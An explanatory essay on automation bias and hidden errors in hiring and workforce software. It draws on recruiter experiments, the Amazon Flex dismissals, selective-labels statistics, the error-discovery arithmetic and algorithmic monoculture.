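Wrong advice from the algorithm narrowed the gap between participants' scores for the two candidates by about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale, enough to put the weaker candidate ahead. Wrong advice from the expert had no statistically clear effect on the scores. Right advice from the algorithm widened the gap by less than 0.1 points, so recruiters in this experiment would have lost little by ignoring the algorithm.

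Participants also trusted the algorithm's wrong advice nearly as much as its correct advice, rating it about 6.5 versus 6.6 out of 9. Most probably did not notice the errors.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux are cautious about calling this automation bias. More than a third of the recruiters preferred the weaker candidate even without advice, so the "right" answer was less obvious than the researchers intended. Participants may also have reasoned that the algorithm had detected something they had missed. That would be sensible if they knew it had a good record, but they had only just encountered the product and had no record to go on.

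### What "up to 90%" means

The most widely quoted figure on biased hiring tools comes from Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited members of the US public online and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them across eight high-status occupations, such as nurse practitioner, and eight low-status ones, such as housekeeper.

In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates had similar qualifications. Two of these were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, as indicated by their names and their memberships of student and cultural associations. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked that person. So every round they analysed had two picks from one group and one from the other.

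The recommendations came from a simulated AI with a fixed racial preference. In the severe version, it recommended both candidates from one group and none from the other. In the moderate version, it favoured either White candidates or the other group, at about the rate that three real language models favoured White candidates when the researchers had them rank CVs. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant picked mostly White candidates.

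| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favour White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

The "up to 90%" figure is for high-status jobs under severe bias. It is a statistical estimate of the probability that at least two of a participant's three picks belonged to the group the AI favoured, not the share of all picks from that group or the share of recommendations that participants accepted.

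Given the study's design, each qualified candidate for a high-status job had about a 75% chance of an interview without AI, whatever their race. When the AI was severely biased, the chance was 95% for a candidate from the favoured group and 55% for one from the other group. If participants had always followed the AI, the chances would have been 100% and 50%, so the actual gap was 40 percentage points out of a possible 50.

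With moderate bias, participants favoured a group at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the AI's own. Under severe bias they followed the AI slightly less than completely, perhaps because a few noticed the bias. Participants who afterwards rated the recommendations as poor had still shifted their choices by about 45 percentage points in high-status jobs when the AI severely favoured the other group. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits what Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux found about stated trust.

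Participants who followed the AI in this experiment were not quite making a commission error, because nothing in the CVs contradicted its recommendation. They had to leave out one of four equally good candidates, and using a recommendation to break the tie is reasonable for someone with four minutes. They also saw each level of bias only once, so they couldn't have recognised a pattern. A conscientious reviewer could defend each choice, even though the choices would still be discriminatory in aggregate.

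### Does a better tool make people more careless?

If people check less because a system is usually right, improving the system should make them check even less. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* turns this idea into a simple model. A reviewer sees the tool's signal about a candidate and works out the probability P that the candidate is good. If the reviewer follows the signal, the decision is right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. Reading the file properly always gives the right decision but takes effort C, measured on the same scale as the probabilities.

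The reviewer therefore reads the file only when P lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, the reviewer reads only when the signal leaves more than a 10% chance of a mistake. A more precise tool pushes P towards 0 or 1, so the reviewer reads fewer files. The final decisions are all right with a useless tool, because the reviewer reads every file, and with a perfect tool, because it makes no errors. In between, some of the decisions on unread files are wrong, so a better tool can, in principle, lead to worse decisions.

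Dell'Acqua acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume reading always gives the right answer. Another simplification, which matters more in employment, is that the reviewer weighs effort only against their own interest in being right. If the signal is 95% certain, skipping the file is rational for this reviewer, but 5 of every 100 such candidates get the wrong decision, and the candidates gain nothing from the saved effort.

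To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 applications for a software job solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so each applicant's real test score was available. Recruiters worked with either no AI or a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. They knew how accurate their tool was and earned a bonus for accuracy. They received feedback on the first 12 applications, and only the last 32 counted.

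| | No AI | 75% tool | 85% tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter followed the tool | – | 53% | 74% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Correct interview decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

Recruiters with the better tool followed it more and spent less time than those with the weaker one. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no tool, so the clearest finding is that a visibly imperfect tool made people work harder. The extra time spent by recruiters with the weaker tool fell from about 12 seconds per application in the first half of the scored work to 8 in the second, possibly because they were getting tired or becoming quicker at the job.

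The evidence that the better tool led to worse decisions is thin. The difference in correct interview decisions, 75% against 74%, could easily be chance. Dell'Acqua finds a clearer difference only after weighting each decision by the recruiter's confidence, and that difference is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would replicate. Collins also points out that the instructions used slightly different words to praise the two tools, so recruiters may have reacted to the wording rather than the accuracy figure.

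In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with high-quality AI were slightly more accurate than those with no AI, though not by a statistically clear margin. Popular retellings have gone beyond these results. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, according to which the recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those without AI.

Collins also objects that recruiters using the better tool were right 74% of the time, while the tool alone was right 85% of the time. In Dell'Acqua's figures, recruiters departed from the tool's advice on about 26 of every 100 candidates. By a rough calculation, they corrected an error in about 8 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about 18. They accepted roughly half of the tool's 15 errors, as automation bias predicts, but they made more errors by overruling it when it was right.

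Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That is correct for the average result here, but removing people would also have left all 15 errors in place. The recruiters were also guessing a maths score from a CV, with no information that the tool lacked. A manager who knows that an absent worker had approved leave is in a much better position to overrule the software than these recruiters were.

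### When people distrust software and when they rely on it too much

Many studies examine the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux cite experiments in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and preferred human forecasts even though the humans made mistakes too. They also cite findings that people trust software less with tasks that seem to need human judgement, and hiring is a clear example of such a task.

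These findings can be reconciled with automation bias. In the aversion experiments, people saw the algorithm fail, while the French recruiters had no such feedback and had to discover the mistake themselves. Distrust seems to grow when people see errors soon after they happen, and over-reliance when errors take effort to spot and nobody points them out. People's stated attitudes toward software seem to matter less. Skitka's students underrated their aid, the French recruiters preferred human advice, and some of Wilson and colleagues' participants called the recommendations poor, yet all three groups followed wrong or biased output.

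The same person can show both tendencies. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overruled the nearly perfect tool about 15% of the time and so lost most of the accuracy it could have given them.

On this reasoning, people will probably distrust software that produces rotas, because a double-booked shift soon becomes obvious. They will probably distrust screening software much less, because a recruiter who approves a wrong rejection usually hears nothing more about it. Even when people distrust a system, they may not be able to correct it. Human resources staff at Amazon knew that the leave software was wrong but had little power to change it.

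Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. In Dell'Acqua's study, experienced recruiters seemed to benefit more from the weaker tool than inexperienced ones did. Among the French professionals who received wrong algorithmic advice, those with more recruiting experience were somewhat more likely to follow it. Both results are statistically weak.

All of these experiments lasted between a few minutes and about an hour and a half. They provide good evidence that people often follow wrong output even when they have just started using a system, but they don't show what happens to a recruiter's checking over a year without incidents. That part of the explanation is based on the research into attention and the arithmetic of rare errors, and is plausible but untested in hiring.

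### One decision for thousands of cases: Amazon Flex

A recruiter who skips a file because they judge the system to be right often enough takes a risk with one applicant, and may start reading again after noticing something odd in the next file. When a manager removes the review step for the same reason, the risk extends to everyone the system will assess from then on, and no reviewer is left to notice anything odd.

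Former Amazon managers describe such a judgement in Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021). Amazon Flex pays contractors to deliver parcels in their own cars. Software tracks whether drivers arrive and deliver on time, and rates them Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk.

Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old army veteran in Phoenix, had delivered parcels for almost four years with excellent ratings. In August 2020 he began having problems that he says he could not control. Amazon sent him to apartment complexes before dawn, when the gates were locked and the offices closed. He called the customer and then driver support, which could not reach the customer either. On another delivery he could not open an Amazon locker, and after 30 minutes on the phone support told him to bring the parcels back. His rating fell sharply and took six weeks to recover.

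On 2 October he found he could not log in. Amazon had e-mailed him that his standing had "dropped below an acceptable level" and that it was ending his contract. He appealed, explaining the locked gates and the broken locker, and received two identical replies under different names. He also wrote to Jeff Bezos. On 28 October Amazon rejected the appeal in a message that did not address his explanation.

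The parcels did arrive late or not at all, as the data showed, but if his account is right, the conclusion drawn from the data was wrong. The software could not detect a locked gate, but driver support knew about it because he had phoned them.

Former Amazon managers told Bloomberg that the company knew handing such decisions to software would lead to mistakes and damaging headlines. They said Amazon decided that trusting the algorithms was cheaper than paying people to investigate mistaken dismissals, as long as it could easily replace the drivers. Drivers were easy to replace, as more than 660,000 people in the United States downloaded the Flex app in the first five months of 2021.

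Amazon disputes this account. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the complaints were anecdotal and did not represent the experience of the vast majority of drivers, and that the company investigates all appeals. Amazon also told the newsletter The Batch, for its article *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, that human managers review drivers the system flags for poor performance and that an algorithm does not make the final decision.

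The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bloomberg's sources said that managers who did get involved usually reviewed cases hastily because they had their own performance targets. A former support worker said that dozens of part-time seasonal staff with little training handled problems for millions of drivers. A manager may well have approved each dismissal, but an approval can be a token one, as the ICO found with recruiters. The evidence is limited because Bloomberg's insiders are anonymous and it interviewed 15 drivers, four of whom said that Amazon had dismissed them wrongly. Nobody outside the company can say how many of the dismissals were mistaken.

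A company might make this choice without any bias. Suppose that investigating a dismissal costs $20 and always reveals any mistake, that 5% of dismissals are mistaken, and that replacing a good driver costs the company $100. Investigating then saves the company an average of $5 per case, which is less than the $20 it costs. But a driver can lose far more than $100. Neddra Lira, a Texas driver whom Amazon dismissed the same month, fell behind on her payments and spent $2,800 getting her repossessed car back. If each mistaken dismissal cost a driver that much, investigating would save drivers an average of $140 per case, seven times its cost.

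A company that reasons this way expects the errors and accepts them, so it is not showing automation bias. But the bias can still affect its estimate that the system is wrong 5% of the time. If few people investigate dismissals, few mistakes come to light and the estimate will tend to be too low.

Amazon did find at least one fault in Flex. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, Flex's designers initially gave drivers too little time to reach the delivery station and corrected this only after ratings had plunged across the workforce. The company could see this fault in its figures because it affected so many good drivers at once. A locked gate in Phoenix affects one driver on one morning, and the figures don't distinguish it from a driver's lack of effort.

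## Why wrong rejections leave no trace

When Amazon's Flex software underrated good drivers, the company could see their ratings fall. But a company that rejects an applicant almost never finds out how that person would have done, even though it learns within months how the people it hired are doing.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome somebody wants to predict, such as good job performance, and labels are selective when the decision itself determines whose outcome anyone sees. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives hiring as another example and says the loss from a rejection cannot be known because it depends on an outcome nobody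 observes.

A manager will usually notice a wrong hire. But when the system rejects someone who met the standard it was supposed to apply, that person goes to work somewhere else or stays unemployed, and nothing happens at the company that could alert anyone to the mistake.

### Two pools with the same success rate

Suppose an employer screens two pools of 1,000 applicants. 200 people in the first pool could do the job well, and 400 in the second. The system advances 150 people from each pool, 100 of whom could do the job well.

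| First pool | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Rejected | 100 (nobody observes this) | 750 (nobody observes this) | 850 |

| Second pool | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Rejected | 300 (nobody observes this) | 550 (nobody observes this) | 850 |

The employer sees only the top row of each table and the number of people it rejected, which are the same for both pools. In each pool, two-thirds of the people it advanced turned out to be suitable. But the system rejected 100 suitable people in the first pool and 300 in the second. The employer's own records are consistent with any number of wrong rejections from 0 to 850.

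The system also improves on random selection much more in the first pool. Picking 150 people at random there would have found about 30 suitable ones, and the system found more than three times as many. In the second pool, random selection would have found about 60, and the system found only 1.7 times as many. The employer can't see this difference either.

How many rejections were wrong depends on why the system stopped at 150. If the employer had only 150 places, even perfect screening would have rejected 50 suitable people in the first pool and 250 in the second. The employer's own loss is then the same in both pools, because 50 places went to unsuitable people in each. If the 150 are everyone above a pass mark, the employer could have advanced more people, and all 300 suitable applicants missed in the second pool were wrongly rejected.

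An employer that wants to improve will work on the errors it can see. Suppose it raises the pass mark for the first pool, so that only 75 people advance and 60 of them are suitable. The employer sees its success rate rise from 67% to 80%, but the number of suitable people it misses also rises, from 100 to 140.

Testing the software on past hires has the same weakness. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites lending research which found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a model is for everyone who applies. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a disparity measured among accepted people leaves out any disparity among the rejected. An employer can still count how many applicants it rejects from each group, since that requires no outcome data, but it can't tell from the count how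 many of those people were suitable.

Asking HR staff doesn't show how many candidates were wrongly rejected. HR Brew's *Nearly one fifth of HR professionals say qualified candidates were excluded* (2022) reports a survey on automated hiring tools. Those who said so were presumably relying on the few cases they noticed, and the other four-fifths may never have come across one.

### How retraining confirms a model's exclusions

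Retraining a model on new results gives it no direct evidence about the people it excludes, because those results cover only the people it selected. Software companies still often present retraining as the way to fix a model's mistakes.

Suppose an employer wants at least 50% of its hires to succeed, and 60% of people who have had a long career break would do so. If the employer hires three such people, there is about a 35% chance that, through bad luck, no more than one will succeed. If the model then stops selecting people with career breaks, those three cases remain the only evidence about them, however often the employer retrains the model.

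The opposite mistake, overestimating a group, tends to correct itself. If a group succeeds only 40% of the time but its first three hires happen to do well, the model selects more applicants from that group, more of them fail than it predicted, and its estimate falls. So over time the model corrects its overestimates of groups of applicants but keeps some of its underestimates.

Careful learning doesn't fully solve the problem. Wei works out the best policy for a decision-maker who values present results more than later ones and faces a uniform group with an unknown success rate. The policy is lenient at first, because each acceptance also provides information, and becomes stricter as evidence builds up. At some point it may be best to stop accepting anyone, and the estimate then stops changing. A run of bad luck can therefore permanently shut out a good group even when an employer follows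 the policy that best serves its own interests.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, used American credit scores to simulate the problem. A new bank needs at least 70% of its loans repaid to make a profit, but doesn't know how repayment depends on the score. It first lends to people who score above a cut-off, records who repays, fits a model to those records and uses the model to set its next rule. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the resulting rule was essentially useless. More data of the same kind did not help, probably because nearly everyone with a high score repays, so their records give little information about where repayment starts to fall.

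They also prove, more generally, that if the first rule is too strict and no update accepts a kind of person whom the previous rule rejected, then no number of updates will reach the best rule. Some common learning methods behave this way once they make no errors on their training data, because they adjust only in response to errors. Giving people at every score some chance of acceptance avoids this problem.

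*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs an extreme case that can be translated into hiring. Every applicant is suitable, but only 10% have a certain feature, such as membership of a rowing club. The model can give rowing a weight from zero up to a maximum, and with any positive weight it rejects everyone who doesn't row. The company then sees outcomes only for the rowers. They all succeed, which seems to confirm that rowing matters, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. The company ends up rejecting 90% of the applicants, all of them suitable. If it could see everyone's outcome, retraining would set the weight to zero and the model would accept everyone.

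Both papers study simplified models, whereas a real screening tool uses many features at once. A tool that never selects anyone from a small college may still learn from other hires to give that college less weight. The proofs therefore show that retraining can fail to correct an exclusion, but not how often this happens in hiring.

Selective data can even help the group that was discriminated against. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, consider managers who hire Black applicants only if they are outstanding at interview, but accept White applicants who are merely promising. The company's records will then show Black employees performing unusually well given their CVs. A model trained on those records will score Black applicants higher than it would have if the managers had been fair.

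This "bias reversal" requires that the managers respond to something real that the data don't contain, and that they hire at least some people from the group. The model instead inherits the managers' bias if it predicts their decisions rather than employees' performance, or if it treats every rejected applicant as a failure. Rambachan and Roth note that hiring software is commonly trained on human decisions.

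### An attempt to see past the missing outcomes

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence from a real employer. It uses 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the basis of the application alone. The company hired only about 10% of the applicants it interviewed, so its employees spent a great deal of time on interviews that didn't lead to a hire.

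Li and colleagues built two models to choose whom to interview. They first trained both on the 2,617 people interviewed before 2018, to estimate how likely an applicant was to receive and accept an offer if interviewed. The models then screened the 39,947 applications from 2018 and 2019, and were retrained after every 100.

The conventional model picked the applicants with the highest estimates, as most commercial tools seem to do. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

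score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the estimate

The bonus is larger for applicants whose education, experience or background is rare in the training data. If one applicant has an estimate of 12% with an uncertainty of 1 percentage point, and another has 10% with 4 points, the conventional model ranks the first higher. The exploring model scores them at about 14% and 18%, so it ranks the second higher. That applicant might turn out to be much better than expected, and the company would learn more from them. As the company learns about a type of applicant, the bonus for that type shrinks.

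| | Recruiters | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Interviewees hired (estimated for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The recruiters chose 2,275 people over the period, and each model had to choose the same number. The shares therefore correspond to roughly 214 Black or Hispanic interviewees chosen by the recruiters, 96 by the conventional model and 553 by the exploring one.

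A company that had bought the conventional model would have seen its hiring yield triple, and its managers would have had good reason to call the software a success. They could not have learned from the yield that the number of Black and Hispanic interviewees had fallen by more than half, or whether the applicants no longer being interviewed were good candidates. The exploring model's results suggest that many of them were. Bad interview results would have lowered that model's estimates for Black and Hispanic applicants, but it kept selecting them at much the same rate for 16 months.

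The shares of interviews can be counted directly, but the yields are harder to establish because both models chose many people whom the recruiters had never interviewed. Nobody knows whether the company would have hired them. Li and colleagues tried to address this problem in three ways.

The simplest test looked only at people who were interviewed. Those whom the models scored highly were much more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' preferences, which the researchers inferred from past choices, had almost no relation to hiring. When the conventional model and the recruiters' inferred preferences disagreed about an interviewee, the company hired 17–20% of those rated highly by the model and 5–8% of those the recruiters preferred. This comparison assumes that the interviewees are representative of the other applicants. If recruiters had already rejected unsuitable applicants whom the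 models would have scored highly, the comparison would make the models look better than they are.

The yields of 32% and 27% come from a second method, which reweights the interviewees to represent applicants who weren't interviewed. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with a certain kind of background and the model would interview all of them, each such interviewee counts 20 times. The method works only if every kind of applicant the model selects had some chance of being interviewed by recruiters, which was true in the data. It also assumes that, among applicants who look the same in the data, the ones recruiters picked were no better than the ones they rejected.

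That second assumption often fails, for instance when a judge sees a defendant in court but the data include only what is in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses how such unrecorded information worsens the problem of missing outcomes. The assumption is more believable here, because the recruiters never met the applicants and worked from standardised online forms. They did see a few details that the data left out, such as the name of an applicant's university, where the data gave only its rank.

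For the third method, Li and colleagues used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much stricter than others. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th, so some people got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Among these borderline applicants, those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired. High scorers on the exploring model were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while high scorers on the conventional model were less likely to be.

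This comparison can work even if recruiters saw information that isn't in the data, but it assumes that a recruiter's leniency affects hiring only through the interview decision, and that strict and lenient recruiters rank applicants in roughly the same order. It covers only borderline cases, so it provides little evidence about people whom every recruiter would have rejected.

The same variation provides a check on the second method. If recruiters were good at spotting qualities missing from the data, the few people strict recruiters let through should have done better in interviews than the many people lenient recruiters let through. They did no better, and perhaps slightly worse.

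The three methods can go wrong in different ways, yet all point in the same direction, which is good evidence that the company was rejecting people it would have hired. But that evidence relies on the company's own hiring decisions, so if managers undervalue some candidates at interview, both models would learn that bias. Li and colleagues had job performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the earlier period, too few to train a model on. No company ran either model live, and each could learn only from those of its picks whom the recruiters had also interviewed.

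Li and colleagues found no sign that either model learned much over the 16 months, so they also ran a simulation. They raised the success rate of Black applicants during 2018 until every one of them would have been hired if interviewed. The exploring model shifted quickly towards them. The conventional model eventually caught up, but it took much longer because it selected so few Black applicants for interview that it had little data on the change. The missing evidence delayed the correction but didn't prevent it, which is a milder effect than the proofs allow. According to Li and colleagues, many employers train a model once and never update it, in which case the model would not correct itself at all.

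### Dismissals and pay errors

Applicants rejected because of a software error usually don't know that anything is wrong. At a company that turns away 95% of applicants at the first stage, even a well-qualified person should expect to be rejected. People who lose pay or a job through a software error usually do know, as Tara Jones did when Amazon underpaid her.

Workers can know that a decision is wrong without knowing why. Jones could not have told from her pay stub that the same fault affected other sites, and the Flex driver Stephen Normandin knew about the locked gates but not how the software had counted them. Amazon knew from their complaints where to look, but somebody at the company still had to find the cause. The evidence existed, since an employer can recalculate a month's pay or compare an absence with the leave records. But a rejected applicant never does the job, so there is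 no record of their performance to show whether the rejection was wrong.

The contrast is weaker for some dismissals. If an employer dismisses someone because software predicts poor performance next year, it will never see how that person would have performed, just as with a rejected applicant. The worker may feel the prediction is unfair but can't show that it is false. Some pay errors are also easy to miss, because someone who receives $50 too much has less reason to complain than someone who receives $50 too little.

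### Human recruiters have the same gap

Recruiters don't find out how the applicants they reject would have done either, and they didn't before employers used software. At the company Li and colleagues studied, recruiters' preferences barely predicted who would be hired. Using either model instead would probably have improved the average decision, so the missing outcomes alone are not a reason to return to human screening.

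But human recruiters disagree with each other, and comparing their results can reveal wrong rejections even if nobody follows up the rejected applicants. Suppose a company assigns 1,000 applicants at random to each of two recruiters. The strict one advances 50 people, of whom 30 prove suitable, and the lenient one advances 100, of whom 50 do. Since the two groups of applicants were alike, the strict recruiter must have turned away about 20 suitable people whom the lenient one would have advanced, assuming that they rank applicants similarly.

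*The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences in leniency between decision-makers to test software, through a method called contraction. The method starts with the people whom the most lenient decision-makers accepted, whose outcomes are known. The software then removes those it rates worst until it has accepted as small a share as a stricter decision-maker did. The final step is to compare the outcomes of the people the software kept with those of the people the stricter decision-maker accepted.

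A model with a fixed pass mark of 60 allows no such comparison. Everyone who scores 59 is rejected, so the company has no outcomes for them to compare with those of people who scored 60. Applying again with the same answers leads to the same result. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, could work out how one vendor's algorithms would have treated applicants for jobs they never applied to, because the algorithms always give the same result for the same input. Several employers might also use that vendor's software to assess the same applicant. A company can restore some variation by changing the pass mark or advancing a few low scorers, but it has to decide to do so, whereas recruiters' decisions vary without anyone planning it.

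Comparing recruiters does not help when they all reject the same kind of applicant. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied calls to a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate. If all the experts screen out a certain kind of case, no outcomes exist for it, and the usual statistical corrections do not work. They suggest learning from the experts' agreement there, but acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief. Similarly, if all recruiters rejected applicants with career breaks because they distrusted the breaks, there would be no more evidence of how those applicants would have performed than if a fixed rule had rejected them.

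Giving every recruiter the same software score may make this worse. If both strict and lenient recruiters only glance at the candidates a tool has marked red, as the manager in the ICO's example did, they will all reject those candidates. The company then has no differences between their decisions to learn from when the tool marks a good candidate red.

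## How errors add up and spread before discovery

An employer that gets little evidence of its mistakes will usually keep making them for longer. The number of people harmed depends on how many decisions the system makes, how often it is wrong, how likely each mistake is to expose the fault, and how long the fault takes to repair.

### How many wrong decisions come before discovery

The discovery probability, q, is the chance that a single wrong decision leads the organisation to find the fault. It tends to be small because the person affected has to realise that the decision is wrong and complain, somebody has to investigate, and the investigator has to trace the mistake to the software instead of just correcting the one case. If one in ten people complains, staff investigate one complaint in ten, and one investigation in ten reaches the cause, q is 0.1%.

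If every wrong decision has the same chance of exposing the fault, independently of the others, discovery takes 1/q wrong decisions on average, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. The system then goes on making mistakes until somebody repairs it. With D decisions a month, an error rate e and R months to repair:

total wrong decisions ≈ 1/q + D × e × R

Suppose a system makes 2,000 decisions a month and 3% of them are wrong, which is 60 wrong decisions a month. If each wrong decision has a 0.1% chance (q) of leading to discovery, the system makes about 1,000 of them on average before anyone discovers the problem. That takes nearly 17 months. If the repair takes another three months, the system makes 180 more wrong decisions in that time. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

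| | Wrong decisions a month | Months to discovery | Wrong decisions before discovery | Wrong decisions during repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60 | 16.7 | 1,000 | 180 |
| Ten times the volume | 600 | 1.7 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Error rate of 1% | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 60 |
| q of 1% | 60 | 1.7 | 100 | 180 |

If a system makes ten times as many decisions, its fault is found ten times sooner, but still after an average of 1,000 wrong decisions. A more accurate system also makes an average of 1,000 wrong decisions before discovery, but over a longer time. Accuracy still helps if the employer replaces the software before the fault is found. Over three years, a system with a 1% error rate would make about 510 wrong decisions on average before discovery or replacement, compared with about 890 at 3%. But there would be an almost even chance that nobody ever found the fault in the 1% system.

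The 1,000 is an average, and the actual number can vary widely. There is a 10% chance that the employer finds the fault within about 105 wrong decisions, and a 5% chance that it takes more than 3,000. Past errors don't bring discovery any closer. If 1,000 wrong decisions have gone unnoticed, another 1,000 are still expected before the employer finds the fault.

An automated system can do more damage after someone finds a fault in it than before. MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment benefits software, kept issuing fraud findings automatically for 15 months after a judge threw one out. If its roughly 34,000 wrong findings were spread evenly over time, about 23,000 came after that ruling. An employer can avoid most of this later damage by switching a system off as soon as somebody finds the fault.

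### When errors are not independent

The formula treats each wrong decision as a separate chance of discovery, but an error is often easier to recognize from several complaints than from one. Several complaints about missing shifts in the same month suggest a fault in the software, while a single complaint looks like a dispute over one shift.

Suppose 1% of the people harmed complain, and the employer investigates only if it gets at least three complaints in a month. With 60 wrong decisions a month, it averages 0.6 complaints and reaches three in only about 2% of months. On average, it investigates after about 43 months and 2,600 wrong decisions. With 600 wrong decisions a month, it averages six complaints and will probably investigate in the first month. The average number of wrong decisions before it investigates is then about 640, so the larger system harms fewer people before discovery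 here. Amazon found the timing fault in Flex in much the same way, because the fault affected so many drivers at once.

Dependence between errors can also delay discovery. A systematic error tends to affect people in similar circumstances, such as workers on medical leave, who may all be badly placed to complain. If support staff treat the first complaint as a one-off, they will probably treat the next one the same way.

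An employer rarely knows q, the chance that any one wrong decision leads to discovery, and using an average guess can make it badly underestimate how many wrong decisions will build up. Suppose it thinks 1% and 0.01% are equally likely. Their average is about 0.5%, which suggests around 200 wrong decisions before discovery. But the expected number is 100 if q is 1% and 10,000 if q is 0.01%, which average to 5,050.

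For wrong rejections, the chance of discovery, q, can be close to zero, because the applicant suspects nothing and the employer never sees how that person would have performed. The number of people harmed is then the number of errors per month multiplied by the months the system stays in use. At 60 errors a month for five years, an employer would wrongly reject 3,600 people without discovering any of the errors.

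### How one wrong record leads to several wrong decisions

The formula counts each wrong decision once, but one program's output is often another program's input. Suppose a faulty time clock marks a warehouse worker absent on a day she worked. It is her third recorded absence in three months, so the attendance software issues a warning. She already has one warning, and a second ends her contract. The personnel system records the dismissal as misconduct. When she applies to another of the company's warehouses a year later, the recruitment software finds the misconduct record and rejects her.

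Every program after the time clock applied its own rule correctly. The chain is hypothetical, but part of it happened at Amazon, where leave programs recorded workers as no-shows when an approval was missing, and the no-shows led to dismissals.

Suppose the clock records 1,000 false absences, 10% of them trigger a warning, and a fifth of those warnings lead to dismissal with a bar on rehiring. The employer has then issued 100 wrong warnings and wrongly dismissed and barred 20 people. Those 20 suffer far more than the others, so a simple count of wrong decisions can hide most of the harm.

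Chains of automated decisions also make errors harder to repair. Fixing the clock stops new false absences, but it does not withdraw the warnings or lift the bars on rehiring, because each program keeps its own copy of the data it received. The employer has to find everyone whose record passed through the faulty clock and undo each later decision separately. If it corrects only the absences, the bars on rehiring may remain for years after the clock is fixed.

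One bad test result can affect many job applications. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. It kept the results and reused them for any other application within 330 days. If an applicant played badly because of a slow internet connection, that result would have counted in every application they made to other employers using pymetrics during that period.

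Wrong rejections can also lead to more rejections. Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that long unemployment reduces a person's chance of getting interviews. If screening software marks applicants down for a gap in employment, it may be penalising them for earlier mistakes by other screening software.

### Why employers might share a tool that makes hiring worse

Kyle Behm kept getting rejected for jobs. He eventually learned that the companies all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have detected his mental health condition. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) retell his story from a book by Cathy O'Neil as an example of what critics fear from algorithmic monoculture. The term describes many employers relying on the same or similar decision software.

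Large employers commonly use algorithms from the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues write that, as of May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from HireVue. Estimates for employers overall are less reliable. Bommasani and colleagues write that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, while Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, write that three-quarters use automated screening tools. Both papers cite the same 2021 report.

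A small bias in a hiring tool can matter much more when many employers share the tool than when only one uses it. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models write applications and nine others evaluate them. In the worst pairing, about 1.8 of every 25 qualified candidates missed the cut only because the writing tool and the evaluator were a bad match. A candidate who loses out this way at one employer may do fine at another that uses a different evaluator, but has the same handicap everywhere if all employers use the same one.

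The best-known theoretical argument against monoculture concerns the overall quality of hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking of the candidates or a vendor's. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than either recruiter's, but both firms would get the same one, whereas the recruiters make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

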